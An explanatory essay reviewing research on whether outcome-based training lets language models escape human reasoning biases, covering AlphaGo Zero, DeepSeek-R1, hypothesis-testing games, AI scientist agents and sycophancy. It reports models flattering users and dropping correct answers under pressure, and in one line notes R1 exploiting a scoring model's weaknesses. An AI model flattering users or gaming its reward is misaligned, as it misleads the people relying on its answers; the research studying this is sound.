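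Go players learn standard corner sequences called joseki. AlphaGo Zero found several by itself. After 10 hours of training, the corner move it played most often was weak. After 47 hours, it most often played a sequence common among professionals, and it later favoured a variation that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn early.

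AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of the human Go tradition and replaced some of it. The larger version still chose the same move as the professionals 51.3% of the time, and many of the differences probably come from positions with more than one good move.

DeepMind later applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi with AlphaZero. Silver and Sutton write that its new strategies changed how people play chess and Go. Human players learned these corrections by studying the program's games, which is a form of imitation.

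Go suits this kind of training unusually well. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, so its simulations never misrepresented the game, and it could play 4.9 million games in three days. (Even so, self-trained Go programs later turned out to have serious blind spots.)

### The same idea for language models

A language model can't begin with random play, because random text would almost never contain the solution to a mathematics problem. Developers start with a pretrained model instead. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, which appeared in *Nature* that September, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples and repeated the following steps 10,400 times:

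1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 32 questions.
2. Software checks the final answers, or runs the code if the question asks for a program. A correct solution scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. The model also earns a reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format.
3. The software compares each solution's score, r, with the other scores for the same question by calculating A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
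4. Training makes the tokens in solutions with a positive A more probable and those in solutions with a negative A less probable, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and ignore the format reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets a score of 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, the scores don't differ, and the model learns nothing from that question.

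Training on outcomes grades only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one. Over many different problems, though, faulty reasoning should fail more often than sound reasoning.

On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also started to write much longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when reconsidering a step.

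This is impressive evidence that a model can learn to reason better without copying more human solutions. But R1-Zero, unlike AlphaGo Zero, started from a base model that had already been trained to imitate a great deal of text. Its 14.8 trillion training tokens included many reasoning traces and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this training gave the base model plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

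### Whether anyone tested the claim about bias

The DeepSeek paper opens by claiming, much as Silver and Sutton do, that relying on human-written reasoning traces "introduces cognitive biases" and that performance is "inherently capped" by the human examples.

The experiment doesn't test the first half of this claim. The benchmarks in its main results cover subjects such as mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions, and none measures anchoring, framing or any other cognitive bias. A model could improve at mathematics without becoming less prone to anchoring, and Kraishan's later comparison found no sign that DeepSeek's reasoning model was less biased than its ordinary one. Marjanovic and colleagues, in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2026), found that R1, the successor to R1-Zero, tends to repeatedly go over the same formulations of a problem, which keeps it from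 exploring others. Outcome training can evidently leave a model with poor habits of thought, whether or not they came from people.

The evidence on the cap is a little better but still indirect. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this for R1, the researchers collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, and people and another model rewrote them in a more natural, conversational style. A copy of the base model fine-tuned on the rewritten solutions scored 59.0% on AIME and 58.0% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, well below R1-Zero's 77.9% and 88.1%.

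The paper attributes the 19-point drop on AIME to the small size of the collection. The solutions were R1-Zero's own in a different style, so the drop doesn't show that a human way of thinking hurt the model. Imitating those few thousand examples had already produced about 70% of R1-Zero's improvement over the base model's 15.6%. After more reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, R1 reached 79.8% on AIME, though only 78.8% on the Chinese olympiad. A clean test would train some copies of a model on human-written solutions and others on outcomes, with similar amounts of computation, and measure their biases as well as their accuracy.

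Guo and colleagues also suggest that human solutions are poor teaching material because they often leave out reflection and checking. This is plausible, but it concerns missing steps rather than bias.

Outcome training can also bring expert opinion back in. DeepSeek's training included 22,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly in chemistry, biology and physics, and rewarded the model for choosing the option marked correct. Anyone can check a mathematics answer key by working through the problems, but a medical key records what experts believed when they wrote it. In 2010, those beliefs included the race adjustment for kidney function. Silver and Sutton's warning about agents that merely match expert answers applies fully to this kind of training.

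### New reasoning or better selection

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes models better at choosing among the kinds of reasoning they already have. Guo and colleagues had hoped it would produce new kinds.

They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

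pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, and at large k it measures whether the model can find the solution at all. An invented example with two problems shows how accuracy can rise while the score at large k falls.

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
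| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

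Lucky guesses could produce this result, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of the 25 hard school mathematics problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The researchers also found that the base model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

Imitation did better on this measure. A model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces solved more problems than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that copying a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model can solve when reinforcement learning doesn't. The traces came from an outcome-trained model, so the result doesn't specifically support imitating humans, but it shows that imitation can pass on better methods as well as worse ones.

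Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that it does. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of problems, including logic puzzles, and reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. The dispute has continued with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026), whose title takes the opposite side from Yue and colleagues.

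Failing at every attempt doesn't prove that a model lacks a solution. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A long training run also blurs the difference between selecting existing solutions and creating new ones, because it can combine steps the base model already takes into a solution that is new for practical purposes. Suppose a solution needs five unusual steps, each of which the base model takes 1% of the time. It would find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems first raises the rate of each step to 50%, the model will succeed about once in 32 attempts.

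AlphaGo Zero explored more directly. During self-play, the program mixed random noise into the network's move preferences at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that it might try any legal move. Go has at most 362 choices per turn, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each of thousands of steps, so random noise would mostly produce nonsense.

Selecting among the answers a model already gives may be enough to correct inherited fallacies. Outcome training can reinforce the right answer even if the model gives it only 30% of the time. A model that has read statistics textbooks surely applies Bayes's rule some of the time, so rewarding correct answers could teach it to apply the rule regularly. Yue and colleagues' result is a bigger problem for errors that everyone in the written record shares, because the model may never produce the better idea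 for training to reward.

### Training against a known bias

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, tested whether reinforcement learning can remove a bias and compared it with imitation. They chose bandwagon bias, the tendency to go along with a majority. They gave small Qwen3 models questions with two possible answers and told them, for example, that "90% of people" preferred one of the answers. In training, the majority's supposed choice was correct exactly half the time, so following it gave no advantage.

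The reward also depended on whether the crowd was right. Leaving out a small bonus for the format, it was:

| | Model answers correctly | Model answers incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd is wrong | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Crowd is right | 1.0 | −0.3 |

Under this reward, a model that is unsure of the answer should agree with the crowd only if it thinks the crowd is more than 61% likely to be right. Wang and colleagues therefore aren't quite right that the best strategy is to ignore the crowd entirely. If the model thinks the chance is 50%, agreeing earns 0.25 on average and disagreeing earns 0.6. The reward slightly favours disagreeing with the crowd, although the larger trained model was still more accurate when the crowd was right (91.9%) than when it was wrong (83.3%).

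For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on examples of correct reasoning in response to such prompts. The table gives the results on subjects the models had not seen in training.

| | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion model: correct, no crowd | 77.0% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| 4-billion model: correct, crowd wrong | 70.1% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
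| 4-billion model: kept its answer when a wrong crowd appeared | 63.6% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| 1.7-billion model: correct, no crowd | 84.3% | 52.1% | 85.1% |
| 1.7-billion model: correct, crowd wrong | 68.3% | 59.8% | 78.4% |

Reinforcement learning helped both models. Imitation lowered the smaller model's accuracy to about the level of guessing but worked fairly well for the larger one. With only 432 test questions, the gap between 80.5% and 83.3% could easily be due to chance.

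Wang and colleagues then read 50 reasoning traces from each kind of training and counted what the models wrote.

| Share of traces that | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| use knowledge of the subject | 34% | 12% | 87% |
| check the answer by calculation or logic | 45% | 12% | 91% |
| explain why they disagree with the misleading claim | 8% | 5% | 78% |
| talk about thinking independently | 15% | 89% | 72% |

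In one example, a question about relativity came with a claim that "authoritative analysis" supported the wrong option. The untrained model worked out the right answer, then switched to the wrong one in deference to the authority. The imitation-trained model wrote that it shouldn't let authority influence it, but chose the wrong option without working through the physics. The third model worked through the physics and kept to its answer.

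This is the most vivid evidence that a model can learn through imitation to sound like a careful reasoner without reasoning carefully. Wang and colleagues call their explanation suggestive because the two methods differ in several ways. The larger model still answered most questions correctly after imitation, so if the traces came from that model, it must have reached many answers without writing out how.

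The results give less support to the idea that training on outcomes corrects biases by itself. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model did no better than before training, even though the crowd was right just half the time. The improvement depended on a penalty for following the crowd to a wrong answer, which the researchers could write only because they already knew about the bias. Longer training might have changed this, since the runs lasted just 200 steps. When the researchers trained the model only on cases where the crowd was wrong, it learned to distrust crowds, and its answers became less stable when the crowd was right.

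Some of the resistance carried over to related biases. The larger model's accuracy rose from 45.9% to 85.0% when the misleading cue was an irrelevant personal detail, but only from 73.1% to 75.6% when it was a claim of expert support. The resistance did not carry over to position bias. Averaged over both orders of the options, the model was right about 70% of the time before training, 66% after reinforcement learning and 75% after imitation. Wang and colleagues did not test anchoring or framing.

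Ignoring the majority can also be a mistake. If most doctors recommend a treatment, that is usually evidence for it, and a model trained only where agreement was uninformative could learn to ignore this evidence. Wang and colleagues report that their model still accepted legitimate authority in one experiment, but say that this needs wider testing.

### From mathematics to judgement

Most human judgements can't be checked against a known answer. For tasks such as writing, Guo and colleagues had another model score R1's responses, and they limited this reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps because longer training led R1 to exploit the scoring model's weaknesses. Getting better at mathematics might still improve a model's judgement in general, but the bias experiments described earlier provide little evidence that it does.

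Forecasting offers a more direct way to train judgement on outcomes. A question such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates by June requires the model to weigh incomplete evidence, as a doctor or a manager does, and the event eventually settles the answer. Developers usually score forecasts with the Brier score,

(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, 50% scores 0.25 and 100% scores 0.30. The best policy is to report the true chance.

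This kind of scoring could correct base-rate neglect without anyone teaching the model Bayes's rule. In Gigerenzer's mammogram problem, a model that forecast 90%, as many of the gynaecologists did, would score 0.74 on average once the patients' diagnoses came in, compared with 0.08 for a model that forecast the correct 9%. Training on those diagnoses would therefore push a model that had learned to answer 90% from the gynaecologists towards 9%.

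Developers can train on past events instead of waiting for new ones, by using questions that were settled after the model's pretraining data ended and showing the model only news from before the outcome. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 such questions, most generated by software. In one version of the training method, they dropped the division by the standard deviation so that large forecasting errors would count for more than small ones.

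Their best system averaged seven forecasts for each question and had a Brier score of 0.193, about as good as that of o1, a much larger OpenAI model of the time. It was also better calibrated than o1, meaning events it called 70% likely came closer to happening 70% of the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (late 2025), Chandak and colleagues trained an even smaller model on questions generated from news reports. They found that its forecasts became more accurate and better calibrated, and that the better calibration carried over to tests unrelated to forecasting.

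These results show that outcome training can improve judgement as well as mathematics. But a model can become better calibrated without any better understanding of the events it forecasts. Suppose it gives each event in a group a 90% chance, and 70% of them happen. Lowering all those forecasts to 70% improves its average score from 0.25 to 0.21, though the forecasts still don't distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. Neither experiment measured whether the models had lost particular human biases, and both started from models that had already learned a great deal by imitation.

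Single outcomes are also noisy. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time, and training then pushes a good forecast in the wrong direction. Human forecasts contain less of this noise, so a model may learn faster at first by copying a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price reflects their combined estimate. But it needs many outcomes to learn where the market is wrong. If the market price implies a 70% chance for a type of event whose true chance is 65%, it takes about 360 independent cases for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

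AlphaGo Zero could play many games in minutes on DeepMind's computers. If a model had learned a mistaken view of how long wars last by imitating people, outcomes could correct it only after many more wars had ended.

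## Whether language models test their own beliefs well

For many questions, an agent could run experiments instead of waiting for events to settle them. But it would have to choose experiments that could show it was wrong, which people often fail to do.

### Wason's number game

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They tried to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and each time he told them whether the set fitted. They could guess the rule at any time and carry on if they were wrong. The table shows how the game might go for a player who thinks each number must be 2 more than the last.

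| Numbers proposed | Do they fit the player's guess? | Do they fit Wason's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 20, 22, 24 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3, 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 2, 10 | No | Yes |

Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The first three answers were certain under both this rule and the guessed one, so they don't change the odds between the two. Only the fourth answer shows that the guess is wrong.

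Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues report in *Failing to Falsify* (2026) that six of the 29 participants got the rule right with their first announcement, and 21 got it in the end. On average, the six proposed 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that fitted it. For the people whose first announcement was wrong, the ratio was 0.24, which means that about one in five of their tests contradicted their guess.

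In 1987, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that a test that fits one's guess is sometimes the right one. Suppose the two rules were swapped, so that the player guesses "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "each number is 2 more than the last". Proposing 1, 2, 10 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes it. Proposing 6, 4, 2 breaks the guess and also gets a no, as the player expected. Tests that fit a guess can show that it is too broad, and tests that break it can show that it is too narrow. Wason's rule was so broad that most natural guesses were too narrow, so his game was especially hard for people who only looked for confirmation.

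### Language models play the game

Jhaveri and colleagues had language models play 80 games of this kind. On each of 45 turns, the model guessed the rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the actual rule. Unlike Wason's participants, it never learned whether a guess was right. The starting numbers always fitted at least four rules. For example, −77, 75 and −47 are all odd, have mixed signs, have the largest number in the middle and include at least one multiple of 3.

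The researchers tested eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, once with a reasoning trace and once without. All eleven proposed more sets of numbers that fitted their guesses than sets that broke them, and the ratio of breaking to fitting sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. In one example, the starting numbers were 12, −36, −36 and the rule was that all the numbers are even. The model guessed that the second and third numbers must be equal, tried 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6, and kept its guess when both sets fitted the rule.

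GPT-4o solved nine games, all with its opening guess. In the other 71 games it ran more than 3,000 tests without finding a rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, solving 73% of the games, with a ratio of 0.66.

The Qwen3 models show what a reasoning trace changed.

| Model | Solved without a trace | Ratio without a trace | Solved with a trace | Ratio with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
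| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |

With a trace, all three solved more games even though they tried to disprove their guesses less often. They may have done better because they thought of more rules or drew better conclusions from the answers.

Models with higher ratios tended to solve more games, but this doesn't show that their tests were the reason, since a more capable model might be better at both testing and solving. The ratio also has the problem that Klayman and Ha described, because it counts tests that fit a model's guess as signs of confirmation bias even when they are likely to refute the guess. For example, one hidden rule in the test games was that all three numbers end in 1. If a model guesses "all odd" and tests three odd numbers, it will nearly always get a no, which refutes the guess, because only about one such set in 125 has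 three numbers ending in 1.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and told them each was equally likely. In some games, a prompt encouraged the models to challenge their guesses. This prompt raised the 14-billion-parameter model's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but the model still solved 79% of its games. The largest model's ratio doubled, but its success rate rose only from 77% to 79%. Only the smallest model improved much, from 69% to 78%. So when the right rule was already on the list, trying harder to disprove a guess made little difference to the two larger models.

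### Prompts designed for people

That experiment's prompt, Think-in-Opposites, came from research on helping people with Wason's game. It is an instruction to pick a feature of the last example and try numbers with the opposite feature. In another method, Dual-Goal, the player has to find two rules, one for sets named DAX and one for sets named MED. The MED sets are those that don't fit the DAX rule, so the answers "DAX" and "MED" carry the same information as yes and no. But because a set that breaks the DAX rule is an example of the MED rule, the player has a reason to look for such sets.

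The six models that used reasoning traces went from solving 42% of games to 56%, averaged over the two methods, and they proposed more sets that did not fit their guesses. Without traces, Think-in-Opposites raised average success by about 6 percentage points, while Dual-Goal lowered it by the same amount. Qwen3-32B fell from 33% to 10% under Dual-Goal.

The improvement is evidence against premise 3, at least for errors in how a model tests its ideas. Psychologists had already written about these remedies, and the models needed no new kind of feedback to benefit from them, although someone had to tell the models to use a remedy.

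### Blickets

A bias can also affect which explanations a model considers. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, using a game that psychologists designed for children. Some objects in the game are "blickets", which can switch on a machine. Any one blicket is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all of them at once. At each step the model can put one object on the machine or take one off, and after at most 32 steps it has to say which objects are blickets.

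With eight objects and two possible rules, there are 2⁹ = 512 hypotheses. If they are all equally likely, the information a test provides, in bits, is

log₂(hypotheses before the test / hypotheses after it).

A test that eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses provides one bit of information. The best test depends on the rule. Suppose two of eight objects are blickets and the agent tries each object alone. Under an OR rule, where any blicket switches on the machine, this identifies both blickets. Under an AND rule, where all the blickets must be present, nothing happens, and 247 combinations of two or more blickets are still possible. In that case, the agent would have done better to put all eight objects on the machine and remove each in turn, replacing it before removing the next, because the machine would switch off whenever a blicket was missing.

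The models did worse with AND rules than with OR rules, especially when there were eight objects. A program that always chose the most informative step solved both kinds of game perfectly in a similar number of steps, so the AND games weren't inherently harder. At times, some models explored less efficiently than a program that acted at random.

Poor exploration explained only some of the models' errors. When the researchers gave models the ideal program's observations, which left a single possible answer, accuracy on AND rules improved, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score.

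GX-Chen and colleagues also compared the models with people from earlier studies. After seeing evidence that a machine followed an AND rule, four-year-olds applied the rule to new objects. Adults tended to keep assuming an OR rule, as did most of the models. The researchers speculate that models may have inherited this tendency from text written by adults, and say that future work should test this.

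The comparison with children also complicates the case for learning from experience. Adults have far more experience of the world than four-year-olds, and they may have learned from it to expect a single sufficient cause. If so, an agent that learned only from its own experience could acquire the same bias.

To reduce the bias, the researchers had the model list many hypotheses before it started, treat them as equally likely, and choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses, the model did as well with AND rules as with OR rules. The model came up with the hypotheses itself, so it could already think of AND rules. The researchers have not yet shown that the method works for more complicated causes, where the model might not list the right hypothesis.

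### Learning to experiment by imitation

If most people test their ideas poorly, a model that imitates them may do so too. But the written record also includes good experiments, and *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a system can learn to experiment by imitating experiments.

They trained a small neural network to imitate an expert program. Five variables, A to E, affected one another differently in each task. The expert first changed each variable in turn to measure its effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used those results to choose the best action. The network learned only to predict the expert's actions.

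In the training examples, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers tested the network on tasks where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran its own experiments, found the connection and came close to the highest possible reward. Its actions matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple shortcuts, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value so far.

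The network had copied a method of finding things out and used it to reach a conclusion that was false in every example it had learned from. This is a clear, if small, counterexample to the idea that an imitator can only repeat what its sources believed. The result also supports part of Silver and Sutton's case, because the network still had to act, and a follow-up experiment found that watching the variables at test time was not enough.

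The expert in this study also always ran the right experiments, which made it a much better teacher than people usually are. The systems were small, with at most ten variables and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

They found something similar in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It played a game in which the colour, shape or texture of an object determined the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples that covered only two of these features. Chinchilla could still investigate the third, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

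Jhaveri and colleagues later used imitation to teach models the habit of challenging their own guesses. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on tests that each model had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then removed the prompt. The fine-tuning did not include the last three tasks in the table. In the mathematics tasks, the models could retry up to five times after being told that an answer was wrong.

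| Share solved | 8-billion model, before | After | 32-billion model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | 21% | 35% | 41% | 64% |
| Blickets | 32% | 34% | 57% | 77% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 33% | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| Beyond AIME mathematics | 30% | 40% | 52% | 54% |

The larger model improved significantly on the number game and on blickets, but not on mathematics. The smaller model improved significantly only on mathematics, where the evidence was fairly weak because AIME 2025 has 30 problems and the *p*-values were about 0.04. So neither model clearly improved on both kinds of new task. The smaller model learned more when it imitated tests that the larger, 32-billion-parameter model had proposed under the prompt, after which it solved 59% of the number games.

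### Research agents and contrary evidence

Number games and blickets are simpler than real research. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined more than 25,000 runs by agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. The agents worked on eight kinds of scientific task, such as identifying the ions in a solution or simulating molecules. In 68% of the runs, the agent ignored a result it had obtained. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and in just 26%, it revised one because evidence had refuted it.

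These figures may overstate the problem. They count runs rather than pieces of evidence, and an agent that ignored just 5% of its results would have a 68% chance of ignoring at least one in a run with 22 results. The 26% also isn't the share of refuted beliefs that agents gave up, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise, and some tasks only required it to carry out a known procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, also did the labelling.

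Ríos-García and colleagues then gave agents the opening steps of successful runs. On the tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, this helped only when the steps led almost to the answer. An example of good reasoning therefore helped much less here than it had with Chinchilla.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) also reports that an agent that planned its own work moved from hypotheses to tests but never stated a belief and then updated it based on the evidence. It did so when the researchers imposed a protocol that required it. The agent may have been revising its beliefs earlier without writing this down, but a person reading its record couldn't have known.

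In the most informative study, the researchers knew the right answer and what every possible experiment would have revealed. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) simulated organisms with 20 genes, three external signals and three observable traits. Each organism had one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and watch the traits change. It then had to name the fault and propose a treatment.

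All seven models tested were better at treating the organisms than at explaining what was wrong with them. Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but named the fault in only 55%. A model can cure an organism without identifying the fault because changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another. Training that rewarded only cures would have rewarded the model even when its diagnosis was wrong.

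The agents barely looked for experiments that could separate the true fault from its rivals. Such experiments made up 24.1% of their choices, compared with 19.2% for random choices. Even so, they came across at least one in 91% of sessions where such rivals existed. In those sessions, they named the right fault only 30% of the time. (A blind guess among the possible faults would be right about 2% of the time.)

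One agent suspected a gene labelled G008 and tested it in three ways. All three results fitted the true fault better than they fitted G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments and still concluded that G008 was at fault, but its treatment worked.

To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models evidence from earlier sessions with different amounts of help.

- When the researchers supplied one result, two possible faults and the result that each fault predicted, six of the seven models were at or near a perfect score, both at interpreting the result and at deciding whether to change a hypothesis. The exception, DeepSeek V3, gave up a contradicted hypothesis 94% of the time but kept a supported one only 74% of the time.
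- When the models had to find the decisive result in a full record but still had the predictions, they scored between 88% and 100%.
- When they had to work out the predictions themselves, their scores fell to between 51% and 74%.

These models could generally revise their beliefs. They updated well by Bayes's rule when someone told them how probable each result was under each hypothesis, but they were much worse at working out those probabilities themselves. More experiments wouldn't necessarily fix that, and sessions with more experiments were no more likely to end in a correct diagnosis.

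The models also treated uninformative results as evidence. When two faults would produce such similar measurements that noise could account for the difference, the models recognised this in only 30% to 53% of cases. They usually chose the fault whose predicted measurement was slightly closer to the result.

Agents that tried both raising and lowering the activity of the true cause diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that changed it in only one direction. Testing in both directions may have made the evidence clearer, but agents that already suspected the right cause may also have tested it more thoroughly.

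Misleading data makes the task even harder. *CausalGame* (2026) put agents in games with hidden confounders and other traps. In one case, an agent saw only the drones that had survived, so it had to account for those that hadn't. None of the agents showed reliable causal thinking.

### Worlds with different laws

Developers have since replaced most of these models. GPT-4o, from 2024, appears in four of the studies above, and even Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest. Somewhat newer evidence comes from *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) by ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. In its test, an agent named Albert explored five virtual worlds, with three to six simulated instruments in each. The worlds covered chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect, and each had about five rules that differ from those on Earth. Albert had up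 to 24 hours to propose hypotheses, test them and submit a theory.

This comes closer than the number games to testing whether a model can set aside what it learned from human writing. An agent that assumed ordinary chemistry would have been wrong about Albert's chemistry world, and could have discovered its error only through its experiments.

With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found only two chemistry rules but all the causal rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. ARIA reports a large improvement in the models released over the previous six months, so results from 2025 models are a poor guide to what current models can do.

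The scoring was generous, however. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. A model with an even chance of finding each of five rules would average 2.5 rules per run, but about 3.4 in the best of three. ARIA also did not penalise incorrect rules, so the score doesn't show whether Albert gave up its mistaken beliefs or submitted them along with the correct ones. And because ARIA has kept the details of the worlds secret to keep them out of training data, outsiders can't judge how strange the rules were.

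## When feedback teaches a new error

ARIA's decision not to penalise incorrect rules affected only the score it published. If ARIA had also trained Albert on that score, Albert might have learned to submit every rule it could think of, true or false. Flawed feedback can therefore teach a model errors that it did not learn by imitating people.

### Approval and flattery

People who rate a model's answers tend to like answers that agree with them. Training on their ratings can then reward the model for agreeing with raters even when the raters are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

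Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one example, an assistant correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user doubted this and asked if it was sure, the assistant apologised and changed its answer to India. One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

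To look for the cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and the researchers used the labels to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, although people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

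Even a preference this small can have a large effect. In a standard form of preference training, the ideal result is

new odds = old odds × (P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins))^(1/β),

where the odds compare agreeing with a false claim to correcting it, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with 20% of users' false claims, raters prefer the agreeing answer 56% of the time, and β is 0.1. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 2.8, so the trained model agrees with 74% of false claims. This has the same form as Bayes's rule, with people's preferences in place of evidence.

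If raters preferred the correction 56% of the time, the same training would reduce agreement to about 2%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to comparisons that teach a reward model to treat agreement as good. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) interprets that analysis as showing that the bias in the comparisons determines which way the model shifts.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users so much. OpenAI blamed the flattery on giving too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Silver and Sutton list "likes" among their grounded signals. A thumbs-up does show one consequence of an answer, that the user was pleased, but people usually give it before they know whether the advice works.

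Newer measurements suggest that preference training is often not the main source of flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small open models at each stage of training. The table shows averages over the three families.

| Behaviour | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
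| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Spares the user's feelings when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Two of the families then went through reinforcement learning on checkable results. In one of them, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% after preference training to 94% in the released model. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that checkable rewards don't necessarily reduce flattery.

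*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains why such percentages are hard to interpret. It measures a model's lead for its own answer, log(P(own answer) / P(suggested answer)). If these probabilities are 80% and 10%, the lead is about 2.1, and a suggestion that reduces it by 1.5 doesn't change the answer. If they are 50% and 25%, the lead is only 0.7, and the same suggestion does change the answer. A model that changes its mind less often may therefore just have been more confident to begin with.

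Yao and colleagues found that two kinds of deference had different origins across 13 versions of open models. Every pretrained model moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable person. This is often a sensible habit, and the models probably learned it from human text. Pretrained models rarely gave way to a user who merely objected, but every later version did so more often than the pretrained model it came from. When the user named another answer, most of the later versions gave up answers they were sure of nearly as often as answers they were unsure of, which looks more like compliance than weighing evidence.

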